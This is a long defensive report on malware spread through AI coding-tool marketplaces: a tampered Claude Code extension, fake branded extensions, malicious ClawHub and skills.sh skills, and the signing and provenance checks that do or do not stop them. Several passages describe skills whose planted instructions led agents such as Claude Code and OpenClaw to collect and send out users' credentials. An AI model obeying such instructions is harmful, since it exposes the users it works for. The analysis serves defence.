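Cursor's code editor has its own extension marketplace, which offers Anthropic's Claude Code. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace supplied a tampered copy of the extension from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users received it.

The security company Phorion discovered the problem. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that someone had inserted code ahead of Anthropic's own, and it ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without the user clicking anything. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the computer, tried to open a connection to the attacker's server, and set itself to start again after a reboot. It also sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's email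 address and the names of environment variables, though not their values.

The attack largely failed because of a programming error. The attacker could log in only to computers that accepted remote logins. On a Mac, the code checked whether remote login was off, but without administrator rights the check returned only an error message, and the code proceeded as if remote login were already on. Cursor says the attacker could not have logged in to most of the affected computers. It still told users to clean all affected computers, because removing the extension leaves the attacker's key and the restart mechanism behind.

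Cursor withdrew the malicious version, shut down the marketplace while it checked other extensions, replaced its keys, and worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. In *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, Cursor traced the attack to an access key it had issued to Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. The attacker obtained that key and reached data from one of Cursor's internal systems. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's explanation that the data included another credential, which the attacker used to put the tampered copies directly on the servers that supplied the marketplace.

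Anthropic denied being hacked. One of its engineers said that the attacker "used access to Cursor's marketplace to publish a tampered copy", according to a report in The Register cited in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* (Heaton, 2026). Heaton also reports that Microsoft said the malicious versions never appeared on its VS Code marketplace or on npm.

Users had good reason to trust this extension. Anthropic had written nearly all of it, and Heaton points out that the tampered copy had the real identifier of Anthropic's extension, so checking the identifier would have revealed nothing wrong. Users wrongly assumed that Cursor's marketplace delivered exactly what Anthropic had released. Because they were mistaken about who wrote part of the code, this is not spillover in the strict sense.

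Anthropic's name explains why people had the extension, since they wanted to use Claude Code, but it explains less about why they received the malicious version. Editors update extensions in the background, so some of the 5,000 probably received it without choosing to install anything that day. Cursor's figure combines them with people who installed the extension for the first time. If Cursor's records separate the two groups, they could show how many people chose the extension during those eleven hours.

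The case is better evidence that blame can spread to a provider. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), published on 30 October, opened by announcing that the official extension had been compromised, though it noted that nobody yet knew how. Hall's title also contains the word "official". Microsoft gave its analysis a more careful title, *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Anyone who read only the early headlines would have concluded that Anthropic had failed to protect its software, and Akerlof's disappointed customer, who punishes the brand, might have punished Anthropic for another company's failure. Nobody measured whether users' trust in Anthropic fell.

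### Imitations that used a product's name

Other attackers put a product's name on software its maker had nothing to do with. The security company Trend Micro followed a group that had been spreading malware since at least February 2026 through fake AI tools, some using the names Copilot and Cursor. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code in an npm package. By the next day the group was offering supposed leaked copies of Claude Code, which contained a program that steals passwords and other data.

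The group kept its existing infrastructure and changed the disguise within 24 hours, which suggests that it chose names according to the news. It evidently expected the name to attract people. But people looking for a leaked program know that Anthropic didn't mean to release it, so they can't be relying on Anthropic to have checked the download. Some may have assumed that the file contained Anthropic's genuine code, and others may have been curious about the leak.

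Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (late November 2026) describes fake skills and plugins that steal developers' passwords, GitHub logins and other secrets. The article links to research by AIR Security, which calls the attack TrojanPony.

The figure of 487 GitHub repositories comes from the file name of the article's illustration. Gizchina doesn't explain whether the attackers set up those repositories to offer the fake tools or whether they belonged to developers whose computers the malware had infected. In the first case, the figure counts the places where the fake tools were offered, and the number of victims is unknown. In the second, it is a minimum measure of the harm.

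Developers would search for such plugins by the name "Claude Code" because they need ones that work with it, so the name alone doesn't show that trust in Anthropic led anyone to install them.

An earlier case comes closer to offering a comparison. On 23 January 2026 Koi reported two VS Code extensions that worked as coding assistants but secretly sent developers' code to servers in China. According to The Biggish's *1.5M developers hit*, one, "ChatGPT – 中文版" (Chinese edition), had 1.35 million installations, and the other, ChatMoss, had 150,000. Both contained the same malicious code and were still in Microsoft's marketplace when Koi published its findings. Legitimate coding assistants also send out code, typically about 20 lines around the cursor, so a user who noticed some traffic would have had little reason to worry.

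The extension with ChatGPT's name had nine times as many installations. The brand seems to be the reason, but installation counts alone can't show that, because nobody published how many people saw each listing. The table below fills in those missing numbers with invented figures.

| | ChatGPT – 中文版 | ChatMoss |
|---|---|---|
| Installations (reported) | 1,350,000 | 150,000 |
| People who saw the listing (invented) | 20,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
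| Share of them who installed it | 6.75% | 10% |

With these invented numbers, people who saw the ChatGPT listing were less likely to install it. The name would still have helped the attackers by bringing far more people to the page through searches, but it would not have made those people more trusting. Other invented numbers could give the opposite answer. Even the true numbers wouldn't isolate the effect of the name, because the extensions may also have differed in age, quality and position in search results.

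### Names that nobody had claimed

In the cases above, the attackers copied or altered something that already existed. Attackers can also claim a name in a marketplace before its owner does. On 27 January 2026, Aikido Security found an extension called "ClawdBot Agent" in Microsoft's VS Code marketplace. Clawdbot was then the name of the personal agent now called OpenClaw, whose developers had never published a VS Code extension.

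The attackers registered the name and supplied a working assistant. eSecurity Planet's *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Deploys ScreenConnect RAT* reports that its features connected to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as advertised. The extension also installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate program that technicians use to control computers remotely, which let the attackers control the user's computer. The extension started every time the user opened the editor.

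Microsoft removed the extension after 21 installations, according to the security company SecureLayer7, or 77 by another count. The counts may differ because they were made on different dates. Both are tiny for a project with over 85,000 GitHub stars, but early detection may explain that better than user caution.

People plausibly installed this extension because of its name. Someone who searched the marketplace for Clawdbot's extension would have found this one and no official one to compare it with. But they were trusting Clawdbot, which is not an AI provider. Nobody asked the people who installed it whether they thought Anthropic was involved, though some may have, since "Clawd" sounds like "Claude".

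SecureLayer7 explains that the project later became Moltbot and then OpenClaw after a trademark dispute with Anthropic. Its marketplace also changed its name, from ClawdHub to ClawHub. After each change, people still search for the old name, and a stranger may register the new one first. The fake extension used the project's original name, so the renamings didn't cause this attack. But they made later attacks easier to miss, because users could no longer tell whether an add-on with an old name was outdated or an imitation.

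#### Recommendations for extensions that didn't exist

Koi found a similar gap in several AI code editors. Cursor, Windsurf, Trae and Google's Antigravity are adapted from Microsoft's VS Code and inherited its list of recommended extensions. As Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* explains, that list refers to extensions in Microsoft's marketplace, while these editors get theirs from another registry, Open VSX. Many of the recommended extensions had never appeared there, so anyone could publish an extension under one of their names, and the editors would recommend it to users.

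Koi tested the danger by registering a name for an extension that works with PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and putting a harmless placeholder under it. The placeholder was installed over 500 times, according to the security company Aviatrix. The makers of the editors and the operators of Open VSX then acted to reduce the risk.

The placeholder case is better evidence about trust than most of the malware cases. People install a working assistant for its features, but a placeholder has none, so those who installed it must have been following the recommendation or the name. The case also involves an AI provider, since Google's editor recommended an extension that neither Google nor anyone else had checked. Users who clicked the recommendation probably assumed it led to the extension Google intended.

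It is unclear how many of the 500 installations were due to the recommendation and how many to PostgreSQL's name, and some may have come from automated services that copy everything in a registry. Koi could have measured the recommendation's effect by publishing a second placeholder under an equally familiar name that no editor recommended. If that placeholder had received 400 installations, the recommendation would have mattered little, whereas ten would have meant that it explained almost all of the 500.

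Imitations continued to appear on Open VSX. In June 2026 Pluto Security (2026) described a campaign that republished copies of legitimate extensions, often with a small piece of added code. Many of the listings linked to the genuine project's source code, although unrelated accounts had published them. Some used names related to Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, and others imitated database tools, document viewers and file icon sets. The attackers apparently copied whatever developers might want, and AI products were one popular category.

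The next month Pluto Security identified 150 extension names on Open VSX that unrelated accounts had taken. Developers who moved from VS Code to another editor could get these packages instead of the ones they had been using. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* notes that none was actively malicious when Pluto examined them, but that many had been changed to run whenever the editor started.

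TechRepublic mainly reports on a separate set of 77 counterfeits that the security company Manifold found. They collected information about developers and the automated systems that build and release their software. Manifold found no theft of source code or passwords in the packages it analysed. Some listings promised that certain data would stay on the user's computer, but the code sent it elsewhere, so reading the description carefully would have given users false confidence.

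### Tools that looked ordinary because ClawHub listed them

In the ClawHavoc campaign, which Koi disclosed on 1 February 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub and relied mainly on the marketplace to make them look normal. The attackers presented them as tools for tasks such as tracking cryptocurrency or summarising videos. The instructions typically asked the user to first install a supposedly necessary program, which stole passwords and other valuable data.

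A request like this is common in honest software, since many tools need another program to work. It would look more suspicious on an unknown website than in a catalogue where thousands of other skills make similar requests. ClawHub also belongs to the OpenClaw project, so users may have assumed that their agent's makers had reviewed the skills, as the theory of trust transfer predicts.

But Koi's investigation started from the malicious skills, so it can't show how many users reasoned that way. Some presumably wanted a cryptocurrency tool and used the first one they found. In other cases an agent may have picked the skill itself, as the OpenClaw agent did in Silverfort's demonstration, so the user's opinion of the marketplace would hardly have mattered. The campaign is also weak evidence about trust in AI providers, because a user could distrust all of them and still rely on ClawHub.

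ClawHub introduced automated scanning after the attack, but malicious uploads continued. The two harmful skills that Unit 42 found appeared in May 2026, three and a half months after Koi's disclosure. ClawHub had labelled one of them "Pass".

The "Pass" label changes what a victim's trust was based on. In January, users who assumed that ClawHub had checked a skill were usually wrong, because a listing implied very little. In May, users who relied on a "Pass" were right that the skill had been checked, but the check had missed the malware. Better information about ClawHub's procedures might have helped the January users, but it would have helped the May users only by explaining how often malicious skills pass.

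### A harmful page at a genuine address

Providers also host content that their users make. *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports that attackers used a Claude artifact, a shareable page that Claude generates, to lure people towards SectopRAT, malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Attackers had used artifacts as lures before.

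A visitor who realises a stranger wrote the page may still think Anthropic wouldn't leave anything dangerous on its own site. This is spillover in the strict sense, and a genuine domain produces it more naturally than a name in a plugin's title, which anyone can type.

Attackers have other reasons to choose claude.ai. Publishing an artifact is free, and the attacker doesn't need to register a domain that security companies could block. Many employers allow access to claude.ai because their staff use it for work, so a filter may let through a page there that it would block elsewhere. The page then benefits from the employer's trust in the domain, even if the employee never looks at the address.

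How people reached the page also matters. If an advertisement or message had already convinced them that they were about to get a useful program, the address may only have avoided raising suspicion. To measure the address's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same harmless instructions at either a claude.ai address or an unfamiliar one.

### Clones that waited before they turned malicious

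An add-on without a famous name can still reassure people if it has a good record. In August 2026 the security company Zenity described a campaign on skills.sh, the marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had gathered enough installations. The attackers then added instructions telling the user's agent to collect passwords, access keys and other credentials and send them out.

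As with The Great Suspender, the harmful change came after people had started to trust the software. But The Great Suspender's new owner had bought an extension that already had a good reputation, whereas these attackers built their own reputation with copied work.

Zenity reported that one family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations. This is the number of installations rather than people, and Zenity couldn't determine how many people the attack harmed. The total includes installations made while the skills were still harmless, and some of those users may have removed them before the change.

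The total is also high for skills.sh, where Holzbauer and colleagues found few skills with 1,000 or more installations. A popular skill can be an exception, and automated systems may reinstall the same skill each time they run. But the attackers had a strong incentive to inflate the total, and O'Reilly and Silverfort had already shown how easily outsiders could do this on ClawHub. Without records of separate users, it is impossible to tell how much of the 1.7 million was real demand.

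The attackers waited for a skill to become popular before they made it harmful, so the popularity of the malicious skills partly reflects which ones they chose to activate. It doesn't show that people prefer malicious skills, or that anyone installed them because of a high installation count. Comparing how quickly each copy gained new users before and after its count passed a visible threshold, such as 1,000, would be a better test of whether high counts attract users, provided the counts were genuine.

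AI products played a different role in this campaign than in the fake Claude Code downloads. TechRadar reports that about 30% of the dangerous skills Zenity identified abused Claude Code and OpenClaw to install malware. The agents carried out the attackers' instructions, but the names of the copied skills attracted the victims. A user who recognised one of those names was relying on the reputation of the skill's original author.

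Zenity also found hundreds of package names that someone had registered and left empty, and believes that attackers are keeping them for later. Some may have innocent explanations, such as abandoned projects. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but they couldn't remove the copies already on users' computers. Anyone who had installed one still had to find out about the campaign and delete the skill by hand.

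## What signing, provenance and publisher checks prove

The attackers in these incidents borrowed names, tampered with files and changed add-ons that people had already installed. Different checks address each tactic, and a marketplace may call any of these checks "verification". To see what each check proves, suppose the developer of the release-notes skill owns the domain notes-tools.example, keeps the skill in the GitHub repository notes-tools/release-notes, and publishes it on a marketplace that supports every check.

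That marketplace is hypothetical. In February 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace did not require skills to have a signature, a formal review or a list of what they need to access, according to Bhardwaj's *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026).

### Control of a name

To check a domain, the marketplace gives the developer a random string to add to the domain's public records, then looks for it there. Only someone who can edit the records could have added it. To check an account, the marketplace asks the developer to log in through GitHub, which confirms the account's name.

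Both checks prove that the publisher controlled a name at that moment, but not who the publisher is or that the name is the one users have in mind. Someone who registers notes-too1s.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, passes just as easily.

Control of a publisher's account can also change hands. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports a programmer's account of buying the expired email domain of an npm package's only author for eight dollars. With that domain, the programmer could have reset the author's password and sent code to about 70,000 companies. PyPI (2025) reports that it now checks periodically for expired domains. npm freezes important accounts for 72 hours after an email change, but the programmer says this would not have helped, presumably because an author who has let a domain lapse isn't watching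 the account.

Open VSX, an extension registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, shows users whether an extension is verified. Each extension belongs to a namespace, which usually carries its maker's name. According to the foundation, an extension appears as verified only if the account that published it belongs to the namespace and the namespace has an owner. Otherwise, the extension's page shows a warning icon and a banner.

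During the June 2026 campaign of copied extensions, Pluto Security found this warning on several of them. One, Playwright Test Runner, was in the namespace "sakamoto66", but the account "bennett-charles2788" had published it. That account had joined GitHub only days earlier and had no public projects. The warning was correct and gave anyone who read it good reason not to install the extension.

The warning banner for unverified extensions can also appear on honest ones. A developer who creates a namespace becomes a contributor to it, not its owner, so the extension stays unverified until the namespace has an owner. If many harmless extensions carry the banner, users will learn to ignore it. Its absence doesn't prove much either, because an attacker who became the owner of a new namespace with a convincing name could publish without it. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300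 million monthly downloads* describes an additional pre-publication check for extensions that imitate existing names.

### A signature over a file

A signature applies to the file, not the account. The developer's computer runs the packed skill through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one letter of SKILL.md produces a different string. The developer signs the string with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed that string.

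A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the developer is the only person with the key, or that the signer is honest, since someone who writes a skill to steal passwords can sign it too.

What a signature proves also depends on whose key made it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) explains that maintainers sign their own packages on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, while npm signs packages on their behalf. npm's method is easier for maintainers, but users can't detect changes made inside the registry. If Anthropic had signed the Claude Code extension and Cursor's editor had required that signature, the tampered copy would have failed the check. A signature from the marketplace would have helped only if the attacker couldn't get one for the tampered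 copy.

A publisher's signature also doesn't show which registry delivered the file. This helps attackers who put a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's internal one, hoping the company's computers will fetch theirs instead. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) compares several package systems and finds that only NuGet and Hex address the registry's identity. NuGet doesn't enforce its check by default.

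### Short-lived keys and a public log

Developers lose private keys, let them expire or leave them where thieves can copy them. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids these problems by using a new key for each signature.

For the release-notes skill, signing would start when the developer releases a version and GitHub runs a *workflow*, an automated script, on its own computers. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that identifies the workflow and its repository. The workflow creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the public key to the workflow. The workflow then signs the skill's hash, records the signature in a public log and deletes the private key.

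The signature now identifies a workflow instead of a person. Users can look up the workflow's repository, but anyone who can interfere with the workflow may be able to sign as the developer.

The log lets a developer find signatures that someone else made in the project's name, but only if somebody checks it. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, writes that these records helped responders trace what attackers had done to Ultralytics, a Python package. This evidence helps investigators more than it helps an attack's first victims.

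### Where the file came from

A build attestation, which is a signed record, would name the release-notes skill's repository, the workflow that packaged the skill and the *commit*, the exact saved version of the source. SLSA (2026), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades builds by how hard it is to fake such a record.

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What an attacker could still do |
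|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | Write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Interfere with the build from inside the service |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | Get harmful code into the source |

npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2. At that level, a stranger can't produce a record that names the notes-tools repository, so a fake that claims to come from there fails the check. But if the SKILL.md in the real repository tells the agent to send away the user's keys, the record will accurately describe where a harmful skill came from. SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, which adds evidence about who made a commit and whether anyone had to review it.

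A user who doubts the record could rebuild the file from its source and compare the result with the original. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) automated this for 34,005 packages that linked to a source repository, drawn from npm, PyPI, crates.io (for the language Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). The system could compare 50.9% of the npm packages without provenance, and 52.9% of those matched, ignoring differences that don't affect the code. It therefore confirmed about 27% of these npm packages. The equivalent figure for crates.io is about 65%.

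Packages with provenance did better, but mostly because the projects that adopt it have better release practices. When Solarin and colleagues tested the same packages with and without the recorded provenance, the record added at most 3.6 percentage points. The recorded commit can also be wrong, because some workflows edit the source before publishing and provenance records the version before the edit. Most skills should be easier to compare than these packages, since text and scripts need no compiling.

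### Checking the skill on the user's machine

Once the skill reaches the user's computer, the program that installs it can check all of this evidence:

1. It calculates the folder's hash and compares it with the one in the attestation.
2. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature.
3. It confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate and that the log shows a signature from while the certificate was valid.
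4. It compares the repository and workflow in the certificate with the ones the user expects.

The program can do every step except the last on its own. If it takes the expected repository from the marketplace's listing, a lookalike skill passes, because its listing correctly names the lookalike's repository. The user has to get the real repository's name from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website.

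A program can remember who signed the version a user already has and raise an alarm if the signer changes. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this on 165 packages that had at least two releases signed with short-lived keys. An exact comparison raised an alarm for 75.8% of them, largely because the certificate includes the branch or release label, which often changes. Ignoring that label reduced the share to 13.9%.

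pnpm, a tool that installs npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro replayed it on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials, and it flagged 17. The attackers could have got 15 of those past the rule by adding evidence of their own. The rule also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

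*Pinning* fixes the version the user gets. The program records the version number and hash in a file and refuses anything that doesn't match, so the release-notes skill stays the same even if its developer sells the account. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version was already harmful, and it delays security fixes. It also doesn't cover anything the skill fetches when it runs, such as the newest version of another package. If an MCP server runs on its operator's machine, the user has no copy to pin.

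A gentler option is to wait before accepting a new version. In Santos-Grueiro's replay, half the malicious releases were online for 3.1 hours or less, and a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, more than the evidence rule did. But waiting only helps if someone else finds the malware in that time. The sample also includes only attacks that people found and documented, which were probably easier to catch than average.

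### Nx Console: malware with valid credentials

Nx Console is an extension for VS Code and similar editors, made by the team behind the programming tool Nx. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version after malware had stolen a contributor's credentials. The malware came from TanStack, a maker of popular JavaScript packages.

On 11 May the attackers ran their own code in one of TanStack's GitHub workflows and used it to plant malicious files in a store that the project's release workflow also used. When the release workflow ran, the planted code took the workflow's identity token from memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The versions carried valid attestations that named the correct repository and workflow. When npm introduced this way of publishing, GitHub (2025) had said its credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

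Hsu writes in *Postmortem*, the Nx maintainers' report, that an Nx contributor installed the dependencies of an unrelated project that evening, including a TanStack package published 77 minutes earlier. The malware took the contributor's GitHub token and used it within 74 seconds. The project had a rule against packages less than seven days old, but its pinned version of pnpm didn't support the rule and ignored it without a warning.

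On 18 May the attackers used the contributor's identity to publish Nx Console 18.95.0. It passed Microsoft's signing checks, a manifest check and a basic malware scan. A maintainer noticed an automatic email about an unplanned release and withdrew the version from Microsoft's marketplace about 17 minutes after the upload. Open VSX sends no such emails, and the version stayed there for about 36 minutes.

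Microsoft counted 28 installations and Open VSX counted 41 downloads, but Nx recorded about 6,000 activations. One installation can produce several activations, and Microsoft's count may leave out automatic updates, so the number of victims is uncertain.

The malware also contained code for obtaining Sigstore certificates and generating provenance, according to the security company StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). With stolen npm tokens, the attackers could have used this code to publish more infected packages that were validly signed and looked like legitimate builds.

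Every signature in this chain was technically correct, because TanStack's workflow did publish the packages and the contributor's account did publish the extension. The SLSA project argues that a level 3 build service would have blocked the route through the shared files. This is convincing because level 3 forbids one build from tampering with another. Level 3 would not have stopped a thief who already had the Nx contributor's token. Nx now requires a second person to approve each release of the extension. GitHub has added a similar option to npm, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login step.

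Some programmers want npm to also accept signatures from package authors, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. One sceptic quoted by InfoQ replies that a compromised build system will "merrily sign the compromised packages as well". That is true when the key is on the build system, but an attacker would find it harder to bypass an author who keeps the key elsewhere and checks each release.

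Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through a project's own approved workflow between April 2023 and September 2026. TanStack may account for most of them, so the count doesn't show that many separate attackers have used this method.

### How much software has valid signatures

Schorlemmer and colleagues measured signing on four registries in 2023. Docker Hub distributes packaged applications, and Hugging Face distributes AI models.

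| Registry | Files or changes signed | Signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central requires signatures, which explains its high signing rate. Docker Hub's signing tool manages keys for its users, which probably explains why all the signatures there were valid. On Maven Central and PyPI, nearly all the failures involved public keys that were missing, expired, revoked or otherwise unusable. Some of the expired keys were valid when the developer signed, so the table understates how many signatures were good at the time. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no sign that famous attacks or new government guidance led more developers to sign.

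PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023 and introduced attestations the next year. It checks each attestation at upload and rejects any it can't verify (PyPI, 2024). In 2025, 17% of uploads included attestations. Sigstore attributes the increase partly to PyPI's recommended publishing workflow, which now produces them by default.

More recent measurements differ mainly because they cover different packages. Solarin and colleagues counted every package, including abandoned ones, and found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across their four registries in 2026. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and found provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Someone who installs well-known, active packages will therefore see provenance fairly often.

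A package with provenance may still be open to uploads made with a stolen token. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warns that some npm packages set up for workflow publishing still accept ordinary tokens.

### Graded trust for skills

None of these checks examines what a skill does. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that an agent should therefore treat even a signed skill as untrusted until someone has verified that its behaviour matches its stated permissions. Metere works for Enclawed, whose open-source software is the model for the proposal.

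In this scheme, the release-notes skill comes with a signed list of permissions, for example to read the project folder and contact GitHub. Before loading the skill, the agent's software checks that the list is complete, that the signer is on the user's approved list and that the signature is valid. It checks that both the signer and the user have clearance for material as sensitive as the skill's label indicates. Finally, it checks that the signer has the authority to grant the skill's verification level, and registers the permissions. There are four levels:

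| Level | What someone has done | When the agent must ask a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every action it can't undo |
| Declared | An approved signer has read the skill and vouches that it stays within its permissions | Before such actions outside the permissions |
| Tested | The skill has also passed hostile tests | As above, and the session stops if the log doesn't match what happened |
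| Formal | Software has proved that the skill stays within its permissions | As for "Tested" |

Metere calls the top level aspirational. The levels exist because people who must approve every action soon approve everything, as several participants testing MCP servers admitted doing. Trustworthy verification would let the agent ask less often, so each question would get more attention.

A skill can still do harm within its permissions. The release-notes skill needs to read files and contact GitHub, and the Nx Console malware sent out some of its stolen data through GitHub. A narrower permission, such as writing to one named repository, would help. But the "Declared" level still depends on a reviewer noticing the problem, and someone would have to pay for reviewing or testing tens of thousands of skills. Metere outlines the adversarial tests but doesn't report how real skills perform on them.

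Bhardwaj proposes a tool, SkillFortify, that calculates an upper limit on what a skill's code could access and compares it with the skill's declared permissions. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes can't exceed those permissions, but the proof holds only within a formal model, and it is hard to model how an agent will interpret an English sentence.

On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify flagged none of the harmless ones, and its published score implies that it caught 250 of the malicious ones. With only 270 harmless skills tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, scanning a marketplace of 50,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, would produce about 500 false alarms and 93 correct detections.

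The two proposals disagree about how to express trust. Bhardwaj combines a skill's origin, behaviour, history and standing in the community into a score, and maps it to four levels adapted from SLSA. Metere rejects scores because an agent could gain slightly more permission by arguing for it, while a fixed level requires a decision that someone can later audit or revoke. A score that counts popularity would also be vulnerable to faked downloads.

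### Which check stops which attack

This table assumes that the user's software performs each check and refuses to install an add-on that fails. Shan's trials suggest that coding agents rarely look at such evidence unless something makes them.

| Attack | Name check | Signature and provenance | Pinned version | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | Stops it if the marketplace compares new names with known ones | Stop it only if the user knows the real signer | No help | Reduce the damage |
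| Hijacked publisher | No help | Stop a thief who can't also use the publisher's key or workflow | Protects existing users until they update | Reduce the damage |
| Later malicious update by the owner | No help | No help, since the owner can sign it | Protects existing users until they update | Reduce the damage |
| Harmful instructions in a skill | No help | No help | No help if they were there from the start | Stop only actions outside the limits |
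| Harmful page on a trusted domain | No help, since the domain is genuine | No help | No help | No help if the page persuades a person to act |
| Copy altered by an intruder in the marketplace | No help | Stop it if the software requires the publisher's own signature | Stops it if the software has the original's hash | Reduce the damage |

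## What providers can require, and what they have required

A signature stops an attack only if some program refuses files that fail the check, and a provider doesn't control every program. Anthropic decides what enters its own directory and what Claude Code loads, but not what people upload to ClawHub, where it can usually only complain, for example about misuse of its name. OpenAI is in the same position.

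### The rules of the two directories

In their directory rules, Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid hidden instructions, require a tool's description to match what it does, and exclude add-ons that transfer money. In its Software Directory Policy, Anthropic also forbids skills and servers from telling Claude to fetch instructions on how to behave from outside sources. This rule matters because reviewers can't assess text that Claude fetches after the review.

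The companies differ most in how they check identity. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every submission to come from a person or organisation whose identity OpenAI has confirmed. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, reviewers may reject a submission if that identity doesn't match the publisher. For plugins, Anthropic checks write access to a GitHub repository, a much weaker test.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
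|---|---|---|
| Proof of who is submitting | Write access to the repository (plugins); verified contact details (all developers) | Confirmed identity of the person or business |
| Link to the server | The developer must own or control the server's address | The developer places a code on the server's domain |
| Check before listing | Automatic scan, and for plugins a reviewer's approval by default | Automatic scans, then a review |
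| Later changes | New scan for each plugin version; connector developers can change their tools at any time | Daily scan of servers; new upload for changed skills |
| What users see | "Verified" or "Community" on connectors | The developer's confirmed name |

According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer whose plugin uses a server must supply a test account, a video, five cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline. OpenAI scans the server daily after publication. If a tool's new description raises a problem, OpenAI keeps using the old one until the developer fixes the problem or wins an appeal.

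Daily scans can catch changes that one-time tests miss, but they mainly detect changes to a server's tool descriptions. A legitimate note-taking connector could start copying users' notes without changing its tool descriptions.

Anthropic's "Verified" label also depends on more than quality. Anthropic lists a connector that passes its scan as "Community" by default, and may then choose connectors that seem highly useful for a closer review. Reviewers test every tool in those connectors. Developers can't apply for this review, so a missing checkmark doesn't necessarily mean a connector is bad. It may just mean that few people need it.

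Only connectors with the Verified checkmark can display their own embedded websites in Claude. Developers could reasonably see that as a preference, though Anthropic says in an FAQ for partners that it has no "preferred-connector designation".

OpenAI's legal terms promise less than its review process might suggest. Under its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, outside companies' apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI", although OpenAI confirms who their developers are and reviews what they submit. For custom GPTs, the terms state that using "GPT" in a name "does not imply that OpenAI created, supports or endorses the GPT". People may still assume otherwise when they see the name, and most users will choose a GPT without opening the terms.

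### ClawHub and the official MCP registry

The official MCP Registry belongs to the open project that maintains the Model Context Protocol. A publisher must prove control of its namespace by logging in through GitHub or verifying a web domain, so a stranger can't publish a server under notes-tools.example, the release-notes developer's domain.

The registry guarantees little beyond that. At the registry's launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) explained that server maintainers report their own information and that anyone can flag malware or impersonation for removal. The project leaves code scanning to others. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and still calls it a preview. "Official" refers to who runs the registry, so when another marketplace advertises servers "from the official registry," the label doesn't indicate whether those servers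 are safe.

ClawHub began with few checks and added scanning after the attacks of early 2026. On 2 February, VirusTotal reported that it had examined more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills, including 314 malicious ones from a single ClawHub user. One of these was the fake "Yahoo Finance" skill, whose instructions told Windows users to download a password-protected file and run the program inside. Several antivirus engines recognised that program as malware, but none had flagged the skill's folder, which contained almost no code.

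VirusTotal found the problem by having a Google language model read the instructions. VirusTotal advised marketplaces to scan skills when they are published and offered to build its service into OpenClaw's process. By the end of May, ClawHub was passing results from VirusTotal and two other scanners to a language model for a final verdict.

Providers can also take the simpler step of limiting how many uploads each publisher can make. Anthropic limits each organisation to ten plugin submissions in any 24 hours, and at that rate uploading the 314 skills would take about a month. Attackers could get around a limit by opening more accounts, so it works best together with a check on who is behind each account.

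### What the provider's own program enforces

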